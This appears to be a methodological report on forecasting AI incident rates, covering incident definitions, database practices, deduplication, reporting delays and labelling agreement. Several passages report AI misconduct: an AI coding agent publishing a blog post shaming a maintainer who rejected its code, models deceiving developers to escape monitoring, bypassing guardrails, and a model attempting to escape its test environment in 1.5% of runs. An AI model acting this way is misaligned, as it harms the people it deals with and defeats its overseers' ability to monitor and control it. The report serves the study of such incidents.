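# Forecasting AI Incident Rates Across Sectors, Model Families and Deployment Levels

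## What an AI incident forecast predicts

An AI incident forecast estimates how many harmful events involving AI systems will happen, or will enter a public record, over some future period. It can cover something as broad as the number of new entries in a worldwide database next year, or as narrow as the number of injuries one company's driverless cars will cause in one city. Forecasters start from collections of past events. One of the main collections, the AI Incident Database, began as a spreadsheet in 2018. Its director told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

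Other fields have forecast incidents for decades. Aviation analysts relate accidents to flights and passenger miles, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, whose founders took air safety as their model. Epidemiologists estimate current and future cases from late and partial reports. Security analysts forecast how many new software vulnerabilities will be disclosed in a year. Work on AI is at an early stage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied epidemiological tools to AI incidents and found the statistical models inadequate for judging risk without a panel of experts to interpret them. Nowcasting means estimating how many events have already happened when some are not yet recorded. McGregor described the state of it as "possible! But also super hard". Forecasting future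 incidents is harder still. Most uses of AI have no agreed definition of an incident, no good count of use and no duty to report, whereas airlines have the equivalent of all three.

### Four definitions of an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The four definitions that matter most for forecasting differ in how much harm they require for an event to count as an incident.

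The widest of these definitions is the AI Incident Database's. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Harms are "alleged" because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power therefore qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, since its built-in safeguard worked.

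The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm has occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists four kinds of harm: injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition covers psychological harm, reputational damage and copyright infringement during training, and it includes deliberate misuse as well as malfunction. The OECD classes near misses separately, as AI hazards. But its news-based tracker, described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, collects both, so the tracker's combined total includes near misses.

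The European Union's AI Act uses a stricter term, "serious incident", to trigger a legal duty to report. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as an event that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report such an event within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 if someone died, and within two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but later amendments moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

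California's SB 53 is narrower again. It covers only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results
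- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the legislature tied to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The deception clause does not require harm, so even the strictest of the four definitions includes one kind of event in which nobody is hurt. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that New York has since adopted the same definition.

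Four invented events show how far the definitions diverge when applied as written.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A factory robot swings at a worker and a colleague cuts the power in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Not covered |
| A lawyer files a motion with AI-invented citations and later corrects it | Incident | Incident if it cost someone money or breached a protected right | Probably not a serious incident | Not covered |
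| A driverless car kills a pedestrian | Incident | Serious incident | Serious incident | Not covered, unless a frontier model was involved and a listed condition applies |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and nobody is hurt | Incident only if harm nearly followed | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Critical safety incident, if catastrophic risk rose materially |

A forecast of "AI incidents in 2027" therefore can't be judged right or wrong unless it defines "incident." The version of the definition also matters. Atherton and McGregor's guide is a second edition, dated October 2026, and a change in the editors' rules can change the count even if the events themselves stay the same.

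### Count, rate and severity

Once "incident" is defined, there are three quantities to forecast. The count is the number of incidents in a period. The rate is that count divided by exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Severity is how bad each incident is.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the count of harmful conversations rose while the rate fell. It covers conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and treats a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure, meaning all conversations of this kind, rose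 from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

These numbers are rough. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations, along with its scores for ChatGPT's responses, and applied both to every chatbot on the market. The scores came from deliberately difficult conversations, so 60% may well overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they put a 59% probability on rising exposure with a falling rate, 10% on both rising, and 32% on "unclassifiable".

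Neither the count nor the rate measures severity. A conversation that left the user no worse off and one that preceded a death each add one to the count. The OECD definitions separate events by severity into incidents, serious incidents and disasters, where a disaster may exceed a community's capacity to cope. EU law defines risk as the combination of probability and severity. A forecast of counts covers only probability, and mild events will usually make up most of the count.

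### Why recorded incidents rise

Databases do not hold all incidents. They hold the ones that somebody noticed, reported and entered. A simple identity links the records to the world:

expected recorded count = E × λ × ρ

The expected number of records is E × λ × ρ, where E is exposure, λ (lambda) is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and ρ (rho) is the reporting fraction, the share of real incidents that end up in the database. Suppose people use a system for 50 million tasks a year, it causes two incidents per million tasks, and one incident in ten reaches the database. The expected count is 50 × 2 × 0.1 = 10 records. If the database has 20 the year after, people may have used the system twice as much, the system may have caused twice as many incidents per task, or journalists may have found twice as large a share of the incidents. It is impossible to tell from the records alone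 which of these happened, or whether the increase came from a mixture of them.

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both name these three factors, and nobody seriously disputes them, but only their product is visible. In the chatbot case, Mengesha and colleagues found two entries in the AI Incident Database that matched their question for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. By their estimates, exposure tripled and the rate fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, so the reporting fraction must have grown about 3.6 times. If those estimates are right, someone who saw only the database would have inferred that the rate had risen sharply when it had fallen.

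The 3.6 is somewhat suspect because the entries for the two years describe different kinds of events. Three of the twelve entries for 2025 were reports of safety tests and three were composite stories about many users, whereas both entries for 2024 described individual suicides. An analyst who calculates ρ as a residual will also include in it every error in E and λ, and every change in the kind of event an entry describes.

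The identity gives "incident forecast" three possible meanings. Database editors planning their workload need a forecast of records, E × λ × ρ. A health ministry needs a forecast of real incidents, E × λ, recorded or not. A hospital choosing between two products needs λ. If the reporting fraction ρ stays constant, records and real incidents change by the same percentage, so a forecaster can predict percentage changes in real incidents without knowing ρ. That assumption fails when a new reporting law or a wave of press interest changes ρ.

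### Totals and categories

This report splits incidents by sector, model family and deployment level. Sectors include health care, transport and finance. A model family is a line of related models that one developer releases under a common name. Deployment levels range from internal testing, through limited and general release, to systems embedded in critical operations. A cell is one combination of the three, such as a particular model family in general release in health care.

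Official reporting schemes have begun to include some of the information needed to break down incidents by sector, model family and deployment level. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, proposed 29 criteria for incident reports, under headings that include economic context, the AI model and details of the harm. California's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use of a model, which identifies one level of deployment. Model family is the hardest of the three categories to pin down because, as Atherton and McGregor warn, a product can keep its name from 2022 to 2026 and be a technically different system.

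Ten sectors, eight model families and four deployment levels make 320 cells. In October 2025, Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, an average of fewer than four per cell over the database's entire history.

Most of the demand is for forecasts of specific categories of incident, where the data are thinnest. A total is enough for a government deciding how many staff an incident office needs, or for a legislator who wants to know whether the problem as a whole is growing. But an insurer pricing cover for a hospital's diagnostic software has little use for a figure that includes deepfake fraud and car crashes. The hospital and a transport regulator would also need narrower figures. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 AI risk and safety professionals and found that they consistently wanted to know which harms are increasing and which affect their own operations.

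### Forecasts that add up

A natural way to serve both kinds of user is to forecast the total and each category separately. Forecasts made this way, each from only its own series, are called base forecasts. The forecast for the total will almost never equal the sum of the category forecasts. For example, one model might predict 100 incidents next year across two sectors, while separate models predict 60 for the first sector and 30 for the second, a sum of 90. The model for the total may have captured a growth trend that is too faint to see in either sector alone, or a single bad year in one sector may have inflated its forecast.

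Forecasts are coherent when the parts add up exactly to the total. The real counts will add up, provided that every incident belongs to exactly one sector, so a forecast of 100 for the total and forecasts of 60 and 30 for its two sectors cannot all be right. Reconciliation adjusts the forecasts to make them coherent. A forecaster who trusts the sector models can lower the total to 90, while one who trusts the total can scale the sectors up to about 67 and 33. Someone who trusts the total more, but not completely, might change all three and settle on a total of 98, split into 64 and 34. Statistical methods differ mainly in how they choose among such answers, and the better ones use each model's past errors to decide how far to move its forecast.

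Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Forecasts of 10 and 5 add up to a forecast total of 15, but they could all be wrong by a factor of six. Reconciliation also doesn't correct for the reporting fraction, so if the base forecasts predict database records, the reconciled ones do too.

Single-number forecasts have another weakness, especially in small categories. Abraham and colleagues counted 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database over 128 months, an average of 0.59 a month. As a forecast for next month, 0.59 is certain to be wrong, because incidents come in whole numbers. A predictive distribution instead gives a probability to every possible count. Under the Poisson distribution, the simplest model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate, 0.59 a month means about a 56% chance of no incident, 33% of one, 10% of two and 2% of three or more. In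 the data, 57% of months had none, close to the predicted 56%. But this checks only the probability of zero incidents, and a steady average is a doubtful assumption for a decade in which the fleets changed so much.

Distributions can be incoherent too. If the forecast for transport gives a 30% chance of a month without incidents, the forecast for all sectors combined cannot give 50%, because a month with no incidents in any sector has none in transport.

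## How incident databases turn events into counts

Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents using the entries in one database. The count for the same years would have been different in another database, because each has its own rules for what becomes an entry and for when two news stories describe the same event.

An episode from February 2026 entered the public record through more than one source. An AI coding agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and the story spread from there.

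### From event to entry

The matplotlib episode is Incident 1373 in the AI Incident Database. Entries there begin when someone submits a news article, court filing or social media post. Most contributors have only read about the incident, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who counted 4,932 submissions from 123 named people and 934 anonymous submissions. Human editors then decide whether a report describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. The news site Ars Technica covered the episode in an article that reportedly presented AI-generated text as quotations from Shambaugh, and it later retracted the article. The editors recorded this separately as Incident 1392, so one rejected code change led to two incidents in the database.

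The editors also publish lists of new entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 109 for February to April 2026, and the next *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 for May to July. On 21 September, the newest entry on the page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* was Incident 1697, which brought additions since the start of February to 336.

The OECD's monitor has no human editors at the point of entry. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. The OECD takes the clusters tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day, and passes them through a series of language models:

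1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
2. The models label each article in the cluster separately. If most of the articles point to a hazard, the cluster becomes a hazard, whatever its first label was.
3. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three leading articles and adds labels such as industry and type of harm.
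4. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* produces far more entries than the human-edited AI Incident Database. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, together about ten times the 1,460 incidents then in the database. By 12 November the monitor showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, which works out to somewhat more than 20 new entries a day since the spring. The OECD's description of its method gives the daily output as "around 10" in one place and 30 in another.

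More than a third of the spring total were hazards, a label the monitor applies broadly. Its hazards for early November 2026 include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents reported in the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk, severity and regulatory risk level. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's size at 1,600 incidents, all already in the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals together would count those incidents twice.

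AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a separate repository. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an index of similar public reports that uses different methods. It includes controversies, which need not involve harm, so its totals aren't interchangeable with those of the other databases.

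The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, looks for incidents on social media instead of in the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its method in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched X for posts about AI misbehaviour that included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and collected 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave each of the remaining 183,420 posts a score out of 9 for evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't share) or related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. Of these, 895 scored at least 5. After the researchers merged reports of the same event and removed experiments, 698 incidents remained. The matplotlib episode scored 8, the highest in the set.

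| Source | How events get in | What one entry is | Latest size | Additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports, editors decide | An incident with one or more reports | Incident 1697 (21 September 2026) | 336 from February to 21 September |
| OECD monitor | Software filters news clusters | A cluster of news articles | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (12 November 2026) | About 4,400 from spring to 12 November |
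| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model labels AI Incident Database entries | The same incident, with labels | 1,600 incidents | No events of its own |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Language models filter posts on X | A distinct event that scores 5 or more out of 9 | 698 incidents (October 2025 to March 2026) | More than 300 in July alone |

*AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports the July figure as almost double June's, so June must have had somewhere above 150 incidents. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March. Either the monthly count halved in the spring and then recovered, or the counting rules changed. A forecaster would need to know which before combining the two sources' counts into one series.

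### What one entry stands for

An entry can cover one victim or thousands. Incident 1585 in the AI Incident Database covers a Discord moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Two delivery robots hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and each collision has its own entry. The OECD monitor's entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports the Observatory's July count, so more than 300 incidents in the Observatory's data appear as one incident in the OECD's.

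Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms each AI Incident Database entry on chatbots and self-harm represented. The model estimated two harms for the two entries from 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the 12 entries from 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two of the three composite stories. One drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms.

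The sixfold rise in entries becomes a rise of at least 5,000-fold in estimated harms. Neither figure is a usable growth rate. A user who shows signs of suicidal thoughts has not necessarily been harmed by a chatbot, and two entries are too few to serve as a base. Under their own procedure, Mengesha and colleagues report no trend when either year has fewer than three matches.

Some harms have no natural unit to count. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is hard to say when the algorithm's part began or when the harm ended. The database treats the whole scandal as Incident 101, but an editor could reasonably have made each family a separate incident. Disinformation campaigns pose the same problem, since one campaign may consist of hundreds of fake items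 over several years. Chatbots that repeat the same mistake to thousands of users pose it too. For repeated failures, the database's staff proposed in 2022 to record "variants", which are incidents with the same cause, type of harm and system as one already on file.

The choice of unit also affects which statistical model fits. A Poisson distribution may describe the number of entries reasonably well, because they arrive a few at a time. It would give ranges that are far too narrow for the number of victims, because one scandal can add thousands of victims in one month and none the next.

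### Duplicates

The OECD monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably end up as separate events. News about a serious incident often continues for much longer, through lawsuits, trials and anniversary features. The comparison with existing entries catches some of these repeats, but evidently not all.

Mengesha and colleagues also used the monitor for their chatbot question, limiting the search to US cases involving death, physical injury or psychological harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing composite stories and duplicates left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. These extra entries had inflated the growth as well as the yearly counts, since raw entries rose almost tenfold and distinct cases threefold. The AI Incident Database, with a tenth as many entries overall, had six individual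 cases for 2025.

If press interest in a topic grows, follow-up stories about each event continue for longer, and the number of entries per event rises. So a forecaster can't correct the monitor's counts by dividing every year's total by the same number. The OECD calls the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", and its entries are better suited to studying coverage than to counting events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), for example, sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage.

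The Observatory uses a much longer window of 60 days. Shaffer Shane and colleagues first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups within that window that involved the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if the texts were similar enough. Finally, they checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This cut 895 reports to 698 incidents, a reduction of 22%. A long window is more likely than a short one to merge separate incidents. For example, two users who lose files to the same coding tool in the same month may write very similar posts, which the software may count as one incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their count could be too high or too low.

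### Three dates

Each entry has at least three dates: when the event happened, when someone reported it and when it entered the database. These can be years apart. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added Incident 1690, about a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate cameras to track an estranged wife. The news story was from October 2022. The OECD monitor has an entry dated 10 November 2026 about an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government website. The breach happened in June, and the November news was about the government's plan for an AI regulator.

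Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 gives the event date of most new entries. Of the first 122 listed, Incidents 1471 to 1592, only 41 happened in those three months. Another 31 happened between January and April 2026, 47 happened in earlier years going back to 2020, and three have no date. Treating the batch as a count of incidents from May to July would therefore be wrong for about two-thirds of the entries.

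Sorting by event date solves this problem, but the totals for past years then keep growing. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* gives this as a reason its figures may differ from the database's latest ones. Its chart ended in 2024 and used data from April 2025, only a few months after the year ended, so the count for 2024 should be higher by now. The state of a database on a given date is called a data vintage, and two forecasts are comparable only if they use the same vintage or allow for the difference.

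Forecasters can estimate how many entries are still to come if they know when past entries were added, from either entry dates or a series of old database snapshots. The AI Incident Database offers snapshots for download. The OECD monitor has no bulk download and exports at most 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to vary the search dates and combine the exports.

### Editorial batches

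Much of the 36% rise in new entries, from 109 in one quarter to 148 in the next, reflects what the editors chose to look for. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases. Atherton warns that such clusters "should not be interpreted as measures of how frequently harms occurred". The warning also applies to two other clusters in the same batch, one of autonomous-vehicle incidents and one of older chatbot cases.

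The effect can reverse the trend in a single category. Atherton's lists have 16 entries under political influence and misinformation for February to April, and 25 for May to July. Fourteen of the 25 are about Kosovo. Without them, the category falls from 16 to 11. The earlier figure isn't a reliable baseline either, because Atherton spent part of that quarter searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites.

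These searches improve the database as a record of AI harm by adding events that English-language coverage would have missed. But each search also temporarily raises the reporting fraction for one country and one type of harm, and a forecasting model that doesn't account for the increase will project it forward. The simplest safeguard is to mark every entry that came from a deliberate search and fit the model with and without those entries. The roundups make this possible for large searches, though a forecaster has to read the text to find out which entries are affected.

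### Labels

To split a total by sector or type of harm, someone has to label the entries, and people often disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people give the same label to 80% of entries, and random labelling would produce 50% agreement, then κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For labels with a natural order, such as severity, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

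Three groups have compared how language models and people classify AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues measured agreement with ordinary kappa, and the other two groups used weighted kappa. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified ten incidents.

| Judgement | Test | Between humans | Model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the entry match a question about driverless-car injuries? (Mengesha and colleagues) | 3 human raters | 0.56 | 0.69 |
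| Does it match a question about chatbots? (Mengesha and colleagues) | 4 human raters | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| How severe was the harm? (MIT) | 10 incidents, 2 raters | 0.31 | Several models at or above 0.31 |
| What is the EU AI Act risk level? (MIT) | 10 incidents, 2 raters | 0.56 | Four of eight models below 0; Opus 4.6 reached 0.56 or more with revised instructions |
| How strong is the evidence of scheming? (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | 52 posts, 2 raters | 0.70 | 0.77 |

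The best models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is a weak standard for severity, since two experts who read the same reports had an agreement score of only 0.31. The tests are also small. MIT's used ten incidents, so changing one label moves the simple match rate for risk level by ten percentage points. MIT also revised its instructions on the same ten incidents it used for scoring, so the final result probably overstates the model's performance. It plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents held back. Consistency also varies between models. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was 94% consistent with itself and Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

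Mostly accurate labels can still distort the count for a small category. Suppose that 10 of 100 entries concern health care. If a model correctly labels 90% of those and wrongly adds 5% of the other 90, the health care count will be 9 + 4.5 = 13.5, about a third too high. If the entries from other sectors double while those from health care stay at 10, the false additions double too, and the health care count rises by a third, to 18.

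Counts also depend on the cut-off score. Of the Observatory's 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. A cut-off of 6 would have left 182. A slightly stricter scoring model, or a small change to its instructions, could remove most of the incidents from the count without any change in how AI systems behave.

The model family is often missing. Among the titles of Incidents 1471 to 1592, about three in five name no AI product or company, and only one title names a specific version of a language model (GPT-4o). Entries have separate fields for the alleged developer and deployer, so the editors know more than the titles show. But a typical title refers to a "purportedly AI-generated video", and the victim of a deepfake scam rarely learns which tool made the video. MIT attributes around half of reported incidents to systems for generating video, voices or images, so this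 gap affects a large part of the database. The labels shown on the OECD's entries cover industry, harm, autonomy and task, but not the developer or model. Mandatory reporting would only partly help. Paeth and colleagues point out that developers may not know how a customer configured a system, and that logs may be incomplete or destroyed.

The categories also change. Atherton's list for February to April had seven entries for agentic and workflow failures and five for cybersecurity. The next list merged the two into one category with 11 entries. Comparing only the agentic categories would show a rise from seven to 11, but the combined total fell from 12 to 11. MIT rated ten types of harm in its June test, and its tracker now has 13. MIT also plans to relabel the whole database with a new model and new instructions.

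Relabelling everything at once is the right remedy, and language models have made it much easier. Human labelling had often stalled. When the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues found that its two main classification schemes covered only 214 and 188 of them. But relabelling can't correct for a change in what a database collects. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning method in November 2024 and has been relabelling the earlier records with the new one. Any event that the old method rejected will still be missing.

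### What to fix before counting

A forecaster should settle these points in writing before fitting a model, because each can change the count by more than a year's real growth.

- Choose the definition of an incident, note the edition of the editors' rules, and say whether near harms and hazards count.
- Pick one main source. Use a second as a check, and add them together only after matching their entries event by event.
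- Decide whether to count entries, distinct events or victims. Keep composite stories in a separate list, since they may describe thousands of cases or none.
- Set a rule for duplicates and test it by hand on a sample from each year, because the duplication rate may change.
- Use event dates to study risk and entry dates to plan an editor's workload. Save a dated copy of the data either way.
- Mark entries that came from deliberate searches.
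- Freeze the labelling model, its instructions and any cut-off score. If one of them changes, relabel the whole history.
- Give each incident exactly one sector, model family and deployment level, with "unknown" as a permitted value. Reconciliation depends on this, and many public datasets don't do it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts all the users affected by an incident in every sector it touched, and tells readers not to add the sectors together. The OECD monitor also gives some entries two industries, so a forecaster has to choose a main one or divide the incident between them.

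## Which incidents get reported, and how late

Careful coding improves only the entries already in a database. Some incidents enter a database months or years after they happen, and others never do. A forecaster can use past delays to estimate how many incidents that have already happened will be added later. The number that will never be added is harder to estimate, because the database has no record of those incidents.

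### What gets noticed

Before an incident enters a database, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and make it public. Then a contributor, an editor or a news-scanning program has to find the account. The reporting fraction ρ depends on all of these steps and varies widely between kinds of harm.

Mengesha and colleagues warn that news-based databases contain too many acute, dramatic events reported in English and too few chronic or widely spread harms. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, there are usually witnesses, a police report and a company name on the car. Bias in a hiring program is harder to notice, because each of the thousands of older applicants it marks down sees only their own rejection.

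Companies' own monitoring catches only some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues write that developers and deployers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, and then depend on complaints from the people affected. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which customers tend to notice quickly. Both monitors and customers could easily miss a bias that develops slowly in loan decisions.

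Reporting also varies by language and region. Kosovo gained 14 entries in one quarter because an editor searched its press. Other countries with as many incidents but no such search may still have almost none on file.

Differences in press coverage distort comparisons between sectors even if every entry is accurate. Suppose the press covers half of all serious incidents in transport and a twentieth of those in recruitment. Equal counts for the two sectors would then mean that recruitment had ten times as many serious incidents as transport.

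### Press records and mandatory reports in California

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where press-based incident records can be checked against legally required ones. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports, month by month, with the autonomous-vehicle entries in the AI Incident Database. They report an overlap of 85 months, but their stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports in a month.

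The two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relation. Squaring that figure shows that either series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Since press coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series against each other by up to six months in each direction. The correlation was highest, at 0.199, with the database two months behind, but no shift produced a statistically significant correlation, so a simple delay can't explain the mismatch.

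They also gave each month in each series one of six labels, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", by applying the same rules to its level and recent trend. The two series had the same label in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, hardly better than random labelling. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, and those months got a label that no month in the DMV series received. They also looked for dates when the average level shifted, and found three in the database and five in the DMV reports, with two in common.

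Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collision reports to the California DMV fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the monthly average of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database was 0.37 standard deviations higher over the next six months than over the previous six. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise, which was not statistically significant, to a surge in coverage. A forecaster with only the press data would have had no reason to suspect that a fall was the largest change in California's collisions that year.

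Part of the mismatch arises because the database covers incidents outside California and includes some that aren't collisions. Of the three autonomous-vehicle incidents with the highest severity rating, one concerned the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and another concerned claims that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

Small numbers also weaken a correlation, even without any bias. If California averaged nine collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database picked up a random 8% of them, the expected correlation would be only about 0.44. With so few entries, most of the monthly variation in the database would be due to chance. The measured correlation is 0.123, and 85 months of data are compatible with a true value from about −0.09 to 0.33, which is still below 0.44. So small numbers probably explain much of the weakness, but not all of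 it.

The text of the entries was more useful than their number. Abraham and colleagues read the reports and identified Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023. They used these events to date the main changes in the number of driverless cars on the road. But they already knew that history, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel could have recognised the changes at the time.

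### What companies disclose

Companies know about incidents that journalists never hear of. The most formal public disclosures by companies listed on US stock exchanges are their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how often incidents already in the AI Incident Database appear in these filings.

The researchers started with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, individuals, unnamed actors, or organisations they couldn't confidently identify. For each match, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after the incident.

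| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 0.4% to 3.3%. To check their search method, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents from the last two rows and found no disclosure that the search had missed. The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have financial or legal consequences, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million at Cruise.

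No US rule required companies to report AI incidents to investors during those years, and a company might have discussed an incident on its blog or in a press release instead. The 1.3% is also not an estimate of ρ, because every incident in the sample was already public. But an incident series built from securities filings would miss nearly all the incidents the press had found.

The study found only seven disclosures in all, too few to show whether companies' filings are more likely to include severe incidents than mild ones. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents in some form, and four of the 215 in the mildest group. The disclosure rate for severe incidents would have had to reach about 13% for the study to have a good chance of detecting a difference.

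Much larger incident counts exist inside AI companies, but they cover a different kind of event. *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September (Mills, 2026), cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An incident here means that a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a guardrail or trying to evade a monitor, even if the attempt failed. Some incidents happened in real use and others in internal tests, including tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

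Large-scale testing produces such numbers even if misbehaviour is uncommon. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it couldn't complete any other way. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. A company that doubled its testing would double its count, even if the model didn't change. Dividing the roughly 1,700 entries in the AI Incident Database by "tens of thousands" therefore wouldn't give the fraction of incidents that get reported, because the two figures are counts of different events.

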